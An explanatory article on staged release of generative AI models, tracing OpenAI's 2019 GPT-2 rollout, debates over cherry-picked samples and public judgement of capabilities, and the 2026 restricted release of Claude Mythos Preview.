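# Staged release of generative models and public judgement of their capabilities

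## Staged release and the GPT-2 announcement of 2019

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, by model size, user group or feature, with time between the steps to study the effects. Developers use it mostly for generative models, which learn from large collections of text, images or sound and produce new material of the same kind. While holding such a model back, a developer often publishes test scores, a technical description and a few outputs picked by its staff. Everyone else has to judge from these how good the model is, how hard it would be for others to build, and how much harm it could do. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019. The same questions arose again in 2026 over restricted models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

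### Why one prompt gives many outputs

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explaining that it had trained the model only to predict the next word, using text from 8 million web pages. A user supplies an opening passage, called the prompt. The model gives a probability to each word that could come next, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then uses the longer text to predict the next word. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page.

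Each word the model draws affects all the later ones, so a small chance difference can grow into a large one. A story that mentions a biologist in its third sentence may follow the biologist to the end, while another run from the same prompt takes a different subject or becomes incoherent. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, explains two settings that control this randomness. With "top-k" set to 40, the program draws only from the 40 most likely words. "Temperature" adjusts the randomness of the draw, and as it approaches zero the model produces the same repetitive text every time.

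Some randomness is necessary for readable prose, so ten runs of one prompt yield ten different texts, and the developer can publish the best. A selected output, often called "cherry-picked", is one that somebody chose for publication from several. A typical output is one taken at random or the first to appear. Readers cannot tell from the text alone which kind they are seeing.

### Degrees of access

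"Released" and "not released" are too coarse for most real cases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system, whether or not the public knows that it exists.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer opens the system in steps.
- **Hosted:** people use the model through a website or chat program that runs on the developer's servers.
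- **Cloud-based or API:** outside software can send requests to the model, which allows more systematic study.
- **Downloadable:** users can run the model themselves, because the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training has set.
- **Fully open:** the training data, the code and the other components are public too.

A developer can also gate a system, which means admitting only approved people. Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe access at a given moment. GPT-2, for example, started as a staged release and ended up downloadable. A withheld model is one the public cannot use, though its existence or results are public. It may be fully closed or open only to a chosen group.

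Solaiman pointed out that developers of closed systems can cherry-pick what they publish. They may, for instance, show only animals or human silhouettes from an image generator, which tells the public little about the system's general abilities or biases. Developers also do not always control the stages of a release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

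The later paper *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, meaning whether people can use it. The six levels combine the two. The paper divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (interfaces and skills) and utility (what the system is good for, including the languages it handles). Meta, for example, published the weights of its large model Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 private and bore the hosting costs. A free chat window may be more useful than the weights to someone who just wants to find out what a model can do.

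GPT-2 shows, on a small scale, the same gap between releasing a model and making it easy to use. Anyone could download the first version, but using it took some programming. In May 2019 a developer named Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a website where people could play with the released models directly. OpenAI recorded the launch in its timeline that August.

### The GPT-2 release, February to November 2019

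On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for drawing samples from it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, citing concern that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

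One sample shaped the public's view of GPT-2 more than any other. An OpenAI employee wrote two sentences about a scientist who discovers a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued with nine paragraphs in the style of a news report. The continuation names the species "Ovid's Unicorn", introduces an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, quotes him several times, offers a theory about the animals' origin and ends by suggesting DNA testing. It stays on its subject and main character throughout, which earlier systems rarely managed, although it wrongly gives the unicorns four horns.

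OpenAI did not use the term "staged release" for its plan until May, when it described the purpose as giving people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. The full sequence, as Solaiman and colleagues set it out, took nine months:

| 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement, a technical paper and selected samples |
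| May | 355 million | A large set of random outputs, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

(Older accounts give 117 and 345 million for the two smallest models. OpenAI later explained that its original counts were wrong; the models are the same.)

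Between the stages, OpenAI let four partner institutions work with versions of GPT-2 that the public did not yet have. Cornell University studied how credible the model's news stories seemed to readers, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting machine-written text. Partners received either the model itself or a secure interface for generating samples.

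OpenAI set strict terms for its partners. According to the summary that Solaiman and colleagues published, a partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It also had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, which gave the partners some protection. But OpenAI still decided who got access and saw the results first, even though the partners were in a position to check its claims.

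By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By the time the full version came out, two students had published a similar model and other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI wrote in November that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. MIT Technology Review, covering the August report, noted that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

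### What OpenAI disclosed about its choosing

OpenAI was fairly open about how it had picked its samples, and more open than a reader who saw only the unicorn story in a newspaper would have guessed. The February post printed eight samples, each with a note on how many attempts it had taken. An archived copy of OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* from February 2023 preserves them all:

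| Subject of the prompt | Attempts noted |
|---|---|
| English-speaking unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
| Theft of a train carriage of nuclear material | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs | 1 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| Acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 |
| An argument against recycling | 25 |

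If each figure counts every attempt at that prompt, OpenAI generated 70 outputs to publish eight. The two that took 25 attempts each are still visibly flawed. Kennedy's speech breaks off into an e-mail exchange about the reconstruction of his brain, and the attack on recycling lists packaging materials again and again.

In a footnote, OpenAI added that it had chosen the samples by hand and was therefore "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though "we believe they are not too unrepresentative of the sampling process". "Meta" seems to refer to choosing which samples to show at all, rather than choosing among several outputs for one prompt. Readers could learn that the unicorn story was chosen from ten attempts, but not how many other prompts OpenAI had tried and dropped.

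In the body of the post, OpenAI said it usually took "a few tries" to get a good sample. The model seemed able to produce reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics that appear often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could perform poorly on highly technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or give a rate for the harder subjects, so the estimate is hard to check. The attempts listed in the table roughly fit it, since the samples about the celebrity and the orcs took fewer attempts than the one about the robot president. OpenAI also listed typical failures, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and errors about how the world works, such as fires burning under water.

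While the full model was still unreleased, OpenAI put a file of its raw, unselected samples online next to the code. A commenter on the forum Tildes, in a thread titled *Better language models and their implications*, said there were 500 and found some clearly worse than the showcased texts but still extremely impressive. GPT-2 had generated the raw samples without a prompt and with no limit on which words it could draw, whereas OpenAI had used prompts and top-k sampling for the showcase. Part of the difference in quality may therefore come from these settings rather than from selection. OpenAI also published some unselected continuations of ordinary web text, a few of them beside the smallest model's continuation of the same passage.

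In May, OpenAI released far more outputs. For each of the four models, including the two still unavailable to the public, it published 250,000 random samples without truncation and another 250,000 with top-k set to 40, about two million texts in all. Anyone with the skills to process the files could now estimate how good a typical output was. But OpenAI had compiled the set for research on detection and bias, and published it three months after the unicorn sample. The set also could not show how the model would respond to a reader's own prompt.

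### Quality, difficulty and risk

The announcement left the public with three judgements to make at once, and press coverage tended to treat them as one. An article that the World Economic Forum (2019) carried that February took the sample outputs as a sign of "an extraordinary step forward" and said that the model was "so good, in fact" that OpenAI was not releasing the code for fear of misuse. The article thus used a decision about risk as evidence of quality. Risk can differ from quality, since a mediocre text generator may be dangerous if spam is all that anyone wants from it, and an excellent one may be easy to copy.

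The public had the most evidence about the quality of GPT-2's output. Besides the samples, OpenAI published test results that did not depend on anyone's choice of text. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and humans scored more than 92%. According to OpenAI, GPT-2 remained far behind the best specialised systems on question answering, summarisation and translation. These results showed a real advance with clear limits, but they did not measure how well the model wrote a news story. Most people relied on the eight samples to judge that.

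A finished text carries almost no information about how hard it was to build the system that wrote it. OpenAI's description of its method was more relevant. The company called GPT-2 a direct scale-up of its predecessor, which suggests that a rival needed computing power and engineering skill more than a secret idea. In February it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, and claimed only that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement OpenAI had not known whether, or how quickly, other laboratories would develop similar systems. The replications provided better evidence, but they came months after the public had formed its first impression.

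The February post listed possible misuses of the model: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. The samples made these plausible by showing that the model could write passable prose. Whether anyone would use it that way depends on cost, motive and the alternatives, and OpenAI gathered evidence on this during the staged release. The Middlebury group showed that it could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Staff who monitored online forums found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse.

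That last finding was reassuring but narrow. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are hard to observe, and for most of the nine months the public had only the smaller models. They also attributed the early talk of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement, so the warning itself may have prompted some of the interest it was meant to prevent.

People who study this practice, or have to make decisions under it, disagree about how it affects public judgement. Defenders say that selected outputs with honest labels warn the public of what is coming and give society time to prepare, without giving the tool to those who would abuse it. Critics reply that people cannot judge a model they cannot try, because the developer decides what they see, outsiders cannot check it, and withholding the model makes it look more powerful than it may be. Others argue that when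 the strongest models are out of reach, people base their opinion of AI on the weaker ones they can use, and so underestimate what already exists.

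## The case for showing samples and holding the model back

The defence of OpenAI's decision begins with the fact that a developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. If it waits too long, it can still publish later, and has lost only the benefits of the months in between. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, called this the "access ratchet", because access to a technology can widen but rarely narrows again. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, added that recipients can pass files on, so giving a model to a chosen group may end up giving it to everyone. This matters more when a developer knows little about how people will use a model, as OpenAI admitted was the case in 2019.

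Samples are worth showing because they warn people, although irreversibility on its own would be a reason to say nothing. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued for showing them as a warning in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), probably the fullest defence of the decision by someone outside the company. Many critics had complained that GPT-2 contained no new idea, only more data and computing power. Zelikman largely agreed, but thought this made the results more worth publishing, because "it is valuable to see what's actually currently possible" when somebody gives a familiar method more resources. OpenAI concluded that readers would have to become more sceptical of text they found online.

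Zelikman also valued the refusal itself because it made researchers and lawmakers argue about rules while the stakes were fairly low, before a more dangerous model forced them to. He preferred an outright refusal to a fixed delay because nobody could say how long the law would need, and because he thought a refusal would make more of an impression. One section of the essay is headed "Legislation Needs Hype". The heading is candid, but it gives critics an argument, because the public can hardly treat a refusal meant to cause alarm as a neutral report of how dangerous the model is.

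A warning also reaches people who might misuse the technology. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this an "attention hazard" and saw no easy way to avoid it, because the same publicity may persuade platforms and telephone companies to build defences.

How much a warning helps depends on what people can do about it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compared AI research with computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw, the software's maker writes a patch within weeks, and users install it. Habits of trust are much harder to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot simply stop recognising each other by voice. Constant suspicion is tiring and may lead people to reject true information. Zelikman considered several defences against machine-written comments and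 found that verified identities would threaten anonymity, small circles of trusted contacts would create echo chambers, and longer posts would soon stop working as a defence.

### What the delay is for

If adaptation is this hard, it needs time, and OpenAI hoped that limiting the first replications would give "the AI community more time to have a discussion". Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that the delay was meant to give researchers time to work on ways to reduce misuse, and the public time to get into the habit of reading with slightly more suspicion.

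None of this depended on OpenAI being able to keep the technology to itself. Zelikman expected a copy online within a few months, and conceded that the governments and large companies with most to gain from mass-produced text could pay for their own. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that a delay can still hold up people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it themselves, because they gain most from publication. Published weights, in particular, help those who cannot afford to train a model. Solaiman and colleagues similarly expected the staged release of GPT-2 to affect mainly attackers of low or middling skill.

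The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a more general version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that the first model to reach a given level of ability is very expensive, but that the cost of matching it then falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to stop the spread for ever would therefore become more intrusive and less effective every year. Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases, and forecasters can do so by spotting dangerous abilities sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a necessary complement to restricting what models can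 do.

On this view, the value of the delay depends entirely on how people use it. Toner's examples include training the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, building new defensive software and stockpiling protective equipment, all of which take money and organisation. A few published samples might persuade a government to start this work, but people would still have to carry it out.

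Staged release also lets outsiders study the smaller models and estimate where the trend is heading. For example, with unrestricted sampling, OpenAI's first simple detector correctly classified 88% of texts for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. Anyone who measured the small models could have predicted that text from larger ones would be harder to detect. But detectors trained on the small models' text did worse on text from the large ones, so defenders still needed output from the largest model.

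### Why the best output may be the right evidence of harm

Selected samples give a flattering picture of what an ordinary user will get, but defenders of the practice can reply that for some kinds of harm the best output is the relevant one, even if the typical output is poor. For example, someone who wants one convincing false news story can run the model 25 times and publish only the best result.

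OpenAI relied on this reasoning. In May 2019 it listed humans' role in producing text among the factors behind its release decisions. In August it explained that a person had selected the texts in its partners' credibility study in order to simulate a real disinformation campaign. The partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, had each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article 20 times and kept the three or four most readable continuations from each version.

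The argument weakens as the number of texts needed grows. Suppose one output in 25 is good enough and checking each takes half a minute. A propagandist who needs a single article will find one in about 12 minutes on average. A spammer who needs 10,000 different messages must read about 250,000 texts, roughly a year of full-time work. Most spammers would instead stop reading and send whatever the model produced, so the harm would depend on the quality of typical outputs.

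This is awkward for OpenAI, because it feared deceptive and abusive language "at scale". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post by the AI teaching group fast.ai that made a case for release, rightly identified scale as the point to discuss. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 without a good deal of human oversight. Kreps and McCain then repeated their study with an automated process and no hand-picking, which was closer to bulk use. The largest model's advantage over the next largest lay mainly in its best outputs, and the two differed less on average. Releasing the full model would therefore have helped a propagandist willing to pick out the best outputs more than a spammer.

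A bulk operation, however, may not need good prose. Zelikman's main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. This takes only short, varied comments, and GPT-2's typical output may already have been good enough for that. A polished nine-paragraph story would then be weak evidence for or against the danger. Software can also do some of the selection. Kreps and McCain used a script to discard texts with obvious faults, such as stray advertisements. Where a program can test for success directly, as it often can with an attack on software, selection takes little effort at any scale, and the model's best output matters again.

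So the argument is sound for targeted deception and for attacks that a machine can check, but weak for bulk text. Even where it is sound, the public needs to know how many attempts it took to get the sample, because that number roughly indicates how much work an attacker would have to do. OpenAI gave such numbers for GPT-2. Without them, samples show only that a harmful output is possible.

### Publication norms, fixed dates and structured access

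The debate over GPT-2's release produced several proposals between full release and samples alone. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) traced much of the disagreement to different beliefs about the relative dangers of misuse and concentrated power, whether restricting a release works, and how soon much more capable systems would arrive. Someone who expected such systems soon could think GPT-2 fairly harmless and still support OpenAI's decision to withhold it, because the field would need practice at restricting releases.

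Their answer was to develop publication norms: shared rules about what to release, when and to whom, with an agreed process for deciding and someone to pay for it. Biologists already sort microorganisms into risk levels, and computer security has bodies that coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Whittlestone and Ovadya hoped that similar institutions would stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep research to themselves. Ovadya and Whittlestone's other paper listed several ways to time a release:

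| Timing | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Publishes at once |
| Timed | Sets a date in advance, leaving time for defences |
| Periodic evaluation | Reviews the risk at intervals, such as every two months |
| Evented | Waits for an outside event, such as another group's replication |
| Staged | Releases stronger versions in turn, on fixed dates or after outside events |

A fixed release date helps public judgement, because people know when they will be able to check the samples for themselves. It also addresses the suspicion that a temporary delay will become permanent. But defences may not be ready by then. OpenAI's plan was looser. In February the company set a date only for further discussion, and in August it said that a partner's findings or actual misuse could still change its plan to release the full model. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students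 who published a replica, told Shevlane and Dafoe that a delay of about a month is often enough in computer security.

Such norms also depend on cooperation. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that some groups might ignore an agreement and gain an advantage. They also warned that progress often comes in steps too small for anyone to say which one was dangerous.

Shevlane proposes structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can vet users, monitor requests and withdraw an ability that proves harmful. OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was an early example. Publishing a model with parts missing works badly. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run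 it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them a working chatbot.

Structured access lets people enter their own prompts and see the results without the company selecting them, while the weights stay private. The fact that published weights cannot be recalled is therefore a good argument against publishing them, but a much weaker one against letting people use the model. To justify showing only samples, a developer needs a further reason, such as doubt that its safeguards can stop dangerous requests. Structured access also leaves the developer in control of who can use the model, though Shevlane suggested that other organisations or regulators could take over those decisions.

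### How large a jump has to be

By 2024 "staged release" had come to mean little more than opening a hosted model to a few people before everyone else. Some people working on AI safety doubted that this achieved much. They argued that if a new model is only slightly better than those already on sale, introducing it slowly does little to protect society, and a developer does more good by testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring for misuse. In their view, staged release is worthwhile when a model is a large advance in a dangerous field, or when the developer's tests and safeguards are poor. This seems right, but it means the case for withholding a model depends on facts that the public usually cannot check.

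In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that Anthropic would give it to selected companies and software maintainers, with no plans for general release. The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave outside support for the claim of a jump in capability, calling the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving quickly.

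The length of the delay should then depend on how long the defence takes to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, thought that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for the companies that control important software, since they could find and patch their own flaws. Vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles take far longer to prepare, so a few weeks would do little against a model that made biological weapons easier to design. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, which may be a useful buffer for software but looks very short for biology.

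### Whether outsiders can use the time

Delay is wasted if nobody outside the company can learn anything from the model in the meantime. Vanya Cohen, the other Brown student behind the GPT-2 replica, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model for writing fake news, provided some evidence for this. They found that the generator itself was the best detector of such text, and argued that developers should release generators so that others could build defences.

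Supporters of holding the model back reply that a developer can give defenders access to it without releasing it to everyone. Zelikman suggested lending GPT-2 to non-profit institutions under contract for defined research, much as OpenAI did with its four partners. In answer to the Grover result, OpenAI found that a detector based on RoBERTa, a separate language model that does not write text, did better than one based on a GPT-2 of equal capacity. Training the RoBERTa detector required many samples of GPT-2's text but not GPT-2's weights, and OpenAI had published two million such samples in May.

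That answer applies only to the model as OpenAI built it. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, as an attacker might, one of its simpler detection methods fell to 76% accuracy. Running that test on the full model requires access to it.

Project Glasswing is better evidence for the reply, because the partners worked with the withheld model itself. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. But Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Access was also slow to widen. Solaiman and colleagues had found in 2019 that every agreement needed detailed negotiation and every new partner increased the risk of a leak. They suggested vetting people once for several models. Anthropic's October 2026 programme, which has three levels of access for qualified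 security professionals, is close to that idea.

The reply works best when the developer can identify the defenders and give them access, as Anthropic could with the makers of operating systems and browsers. The defenders against false news stories include everyone who reads the news, and in 2019 most of them had the samples, the smaller models and the press coverage of both.

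## The case that people cannot judge a model they cannot try

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, thought the published samples were a poor basis for judging GPT-2. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the essay that Zelikman was answering, he pointed out that OpenAI's staff had picked the prompt for the unicorn story, run the model several times and kept the best result.

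OpenAI reported how many attempts its samples took but not how many prompts it had tried, and without that number even honest counts of attempts could mislead. A developer could try 50 prompts, get a good text at the first attempt on eight of them, and publish only those eight. It could truthfully label each one "first attempt", and readers would suppose that the model nearly always succeeds. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, generally defended the company but also wanted to know how many prompts it had tried.

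### How a prompt can hide mistakes

Zhang's sharper point was that a sentence that would normally count as nonsense may seem to belong in a story that begins with unicorns speaking perfect English. A reader who has already accepted the unicorns may miss the contradictions in the first few lines of the continuation. Those lines give the animals both one horn and four, and they call the discovery a mystery of almost two centuries, although the prompt presents it as news.

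This objection applies more to the unicorn story than to the rest of the showcase, which included a homework essay on the American Civil War and an argument against recycling. However, five of the eight prompts asked for fiction or for reports of events that never happened, and readers cannot check an account of an invented theft for factual mistakes.

Later tests gave Zhang some support. The full model was public by the time Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of this kind of AI, wrote *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), so he could test it with his own questions. When one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Marcus granted that its prose was remarkably fluent and kept to its topic and characters, the same qualities that the unicorn story displays. But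 GPT-2 was right only about 20.6% of the time on a small benchmark he had designed. He concluded that it was much better at surrealist prose than at non-fiction.

Sceptics choose their prompts too, though. The blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) argued that when GPT-2's successor fails at a task, this proves only that the particular prompt did not work, because slightly different wording can produce text of a very different standard. When Marcus and a co-author criticised GPT-3, they used problems designed to be hard for it, after dropping those that a game built on the model had answered sensibly. They disclosed this, but had kept no record of the dropped problems. A list of failures, like a list of successes, can therefore leave out how many prompts were tried. But anyone with access can reword a sceptic's questions and try them again,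 whereas in February 2019 hardly anybody outside OpenAI could do that with GPT-2's unicorn story.

### *The Economist*'s interview

Journalists, like developers, sometimes select which outputs to show. In December 2019 *The Economist* published an "interview" in which GPT-2 answered questions about the coming year. Tom Standage, who wrote the piece, introduced the answers as "unedited". In a separate post, linked at the bottom, he explained that GPT-2 had produced five responses to each question and that he had picked "the most coherent, interesting or amusing". Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really "Interview" an AI?* (2020) called this dishonest. Standage defended himself by saying that he had not altered the wording of any answer. That is true, but few readers would take "unedited" to allow for discarding four answers out of five.

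Marcus complained that the coherence of the interview "came from the reporter", and that for every printed answer there were four less coherent or less funny ones. This is slightly overstated, because Standage could only pick a coherent answer if GPT-2 had produced one, and some of the rejected answers may have been sensible but dull. But Marcus was right about the interview as a whole, because a conversation in which every reply makes sense suggests a consistency that GPT-2 did not have. His complaint also helped prompt an experiment, since Köbis and Mossink (2020) cited it in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* when they set out to compare selected poems with random ones.

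### Results taken on trust

Researchers normally settle doubts about a result by running the system themselves. Zhang observed that nobody was going to question the GPT-2 results, whether or not OpenAI released the model, because OpenAI had a good reputation. But OpenAI had earned that reputation by publishing work that others could check. If laboratories stopped doing so, the public would have to rely on reputations earned from past work. Zhang also warned that "even if you do not lie, others will," and a less honest laboratory could make the same kind of announcement.

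Zhang's essay also shows how easily an outsider can go wrong. It originally described OpenAI's unselected samples as much worse than the ones OpenAI showcased. Alec Radford, the first-named author of OpenAI's announcement, told Zhang that the essay linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang revised the essay and published a correction saying that the unselected samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories". The new version still faulted the coherence of the unselected samples, but it no longer gave readers reason to think that OpenAI had used a few lucky texts to hide a far worse model.

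The correction considerably weakens the complaint about selected outputs. It weakens the complaint about selected prompts less, because GPT-2 had written the raw samples without any prompt. It also counts against the strongest version of the critics' view, since a public file of ordinary outputs settled part of the dispute without access to the model. But Zhang worked in the field and still drew the wrong conclusion until an OpenAI employee stepped in, and newspaper readers were even less likely to find the right file.

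Background knowledge also matters, because specialists can compare a sample with years of worse ones, while most of the public had nothing to compare it with. In late 2016 Lowe had searched the output of similar systems for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, so he found the unicorn story an incredible result however many attempts it had taken. He also noted that few papers, his own included, reported the number of tries behind a sample, and judged that OpenAI had met the standard of its field.

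### Experiments and displays

The worry about what onlookers learn from a carefully arranged success is older than language models. In *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays, which can look alike to an audience. An experiment has an uncertain result and can fail in front of the people watching, whereas the organisers of a display have rehearsed it until they are confident it will work.

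One of his examples was a 1984 train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks. Many people feared an accident, so the Board drove a diesel train into one of the flasks at a hundred miles an hour while millions watched on television. The flask held. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that anyone not convinced by this was "not going to be convinced by anything". Engineers could have learned most of the same things from ordinary tests, as IFLScience's *On July 17, 1984, millions of people tuned in to watch* notes, but the Board wanted to persuade the public.

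The example is useful because the crash was real. But the Board had decided what would hit the flask, how fast and from which direction, and Marshall then drew a conclusion about the safety of flasks in general. Viewers felt like witnesses to a test, but none of them could ask to see the flask tested in a different way.

A page of selected samples is a display in this sense. GPT-2 did write the unicorn story, but OpenAI's staff read it before publishing it and would have shown something else if it had been rubbish. OpenAI did include material that someone trying only to impress would have left out, such as the attempt counts, a list of typical failures and a Kennedy speech that becomes incoherent. GPT-2's scores on standard tests were closer to an experiment, because other people had written the questions.

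A demonstration becomes a test when someone other than the developer chooses the prompts and the results are published regardless of the outcome. Structured access would allow this, so critics do not need to insist that developers publish the weights.

OpenAI did something like this in February 2019, mainly with reporters. It gave a small number of journalists access to the full model before the announcement, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, told The Verge that the company had warned them that the model sometimes broke, and had hoped they would notice this for themselves. "This did happen, but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined," he said (Vincent, 2019, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*). One of the resulting headlines told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. This complicates the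 critics' case, because some of the people who could try the model still helped to spread an exaggerated picture of it. A few hours with a new system, under a deadline and after the developer has warned of danger, may not be enough to judge it well.

### The comparison with Photoshop

Zhang also wanted people to have the model so that they would learn to doubt machine-written text. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as forged photographs. Knowing about forgery protects people in a way that knowing about a bomb does not, because a forgery works only on people who believe it. Stalin's officials could remove executed rivals from photographs and be believed, since few people knew that a photograph could be altered. Today almost everyone knows about Photoshop, and Zhang thought it was good for little more than pranks and brief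 publicity stunts. He thought society would adapt to machine-written text in the same way, and that the sooner people became familiar with it the better.

Zhang argued that an announcement is not enough to make people familiar with the danger, because only keen practitioners read OpenAI's research blog, whereas things that people build with open models reach a much wider audience. His examples were a popular website that displays invented human faces and a computer-generated portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars. GPT-2 was an odd case for this argument, since newspapers around the world covered it, largely because OpenAI refused to release it. But most people mainly heard the claim that the model was too dangerous to publish, which would not help them recognise its writing or guess what it does badly.

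Zelikman identified a weakness in the comparison: fake media had never been so easy to produce, and people had never relied so much on social media to find out what was true. A viewer can ignore a photograph they doubt, but someone who reads 300 comments on a proposed law and suspects that a machine wrote some of them still does not know how many real people object to the law. Lowe argued that such campaigns work because people are swayed by how many others seem to share an opinion, even when the opinion makes little sense.

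Zhang's case for release also depends on the danger being deception. A model that finds flaws in software, as Claude Mythos Preview does, can harm even people who know all about it. Zhang accepted strict control of destructive technologies that are sufficiently dangerous, and even for deceptive ones he would accept a short delay if the developer committed to a release date. His complaint that outsiders cannot check the developer's claims applies to both kinds of technology.

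### How a warning advertises the model

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat* reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called it "Malicious BS" on Twitter. She argued more carefully to The Verge that the decision shut out academics, most of whom could not afford to rebuild GPT-2, but did little to stop states with propaganda budgets, which could afford to.

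Zachary Lipton, who writes about machine learning on the blog Approximately Correct, published a longer criticism within days of the announcement. He considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of dozens of strong laboratories might have produced a month or two later, so he was puzzled that OpenAI acted as if its technology were special. He also thought the company habitually used its blog to win wide coverage for immature research, often by playing up safety concerns. He did not accuse it of simple bad faith, and found it plausible that the fake articles had alarmed its staff.

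The suspicion is reasonable whatever the developer's character, because calling a model dangerous means claiming that it can do something earlier models could not, and a developer that wants credit or investment makes the same claim. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and found that many of them heard OpenAI's warning as a claim to a breakthrough. University researchers already felt that company laboratories received more than their share of credit. OpenAI was also moving away from being a non-profit in 2019 and needed to raise money.

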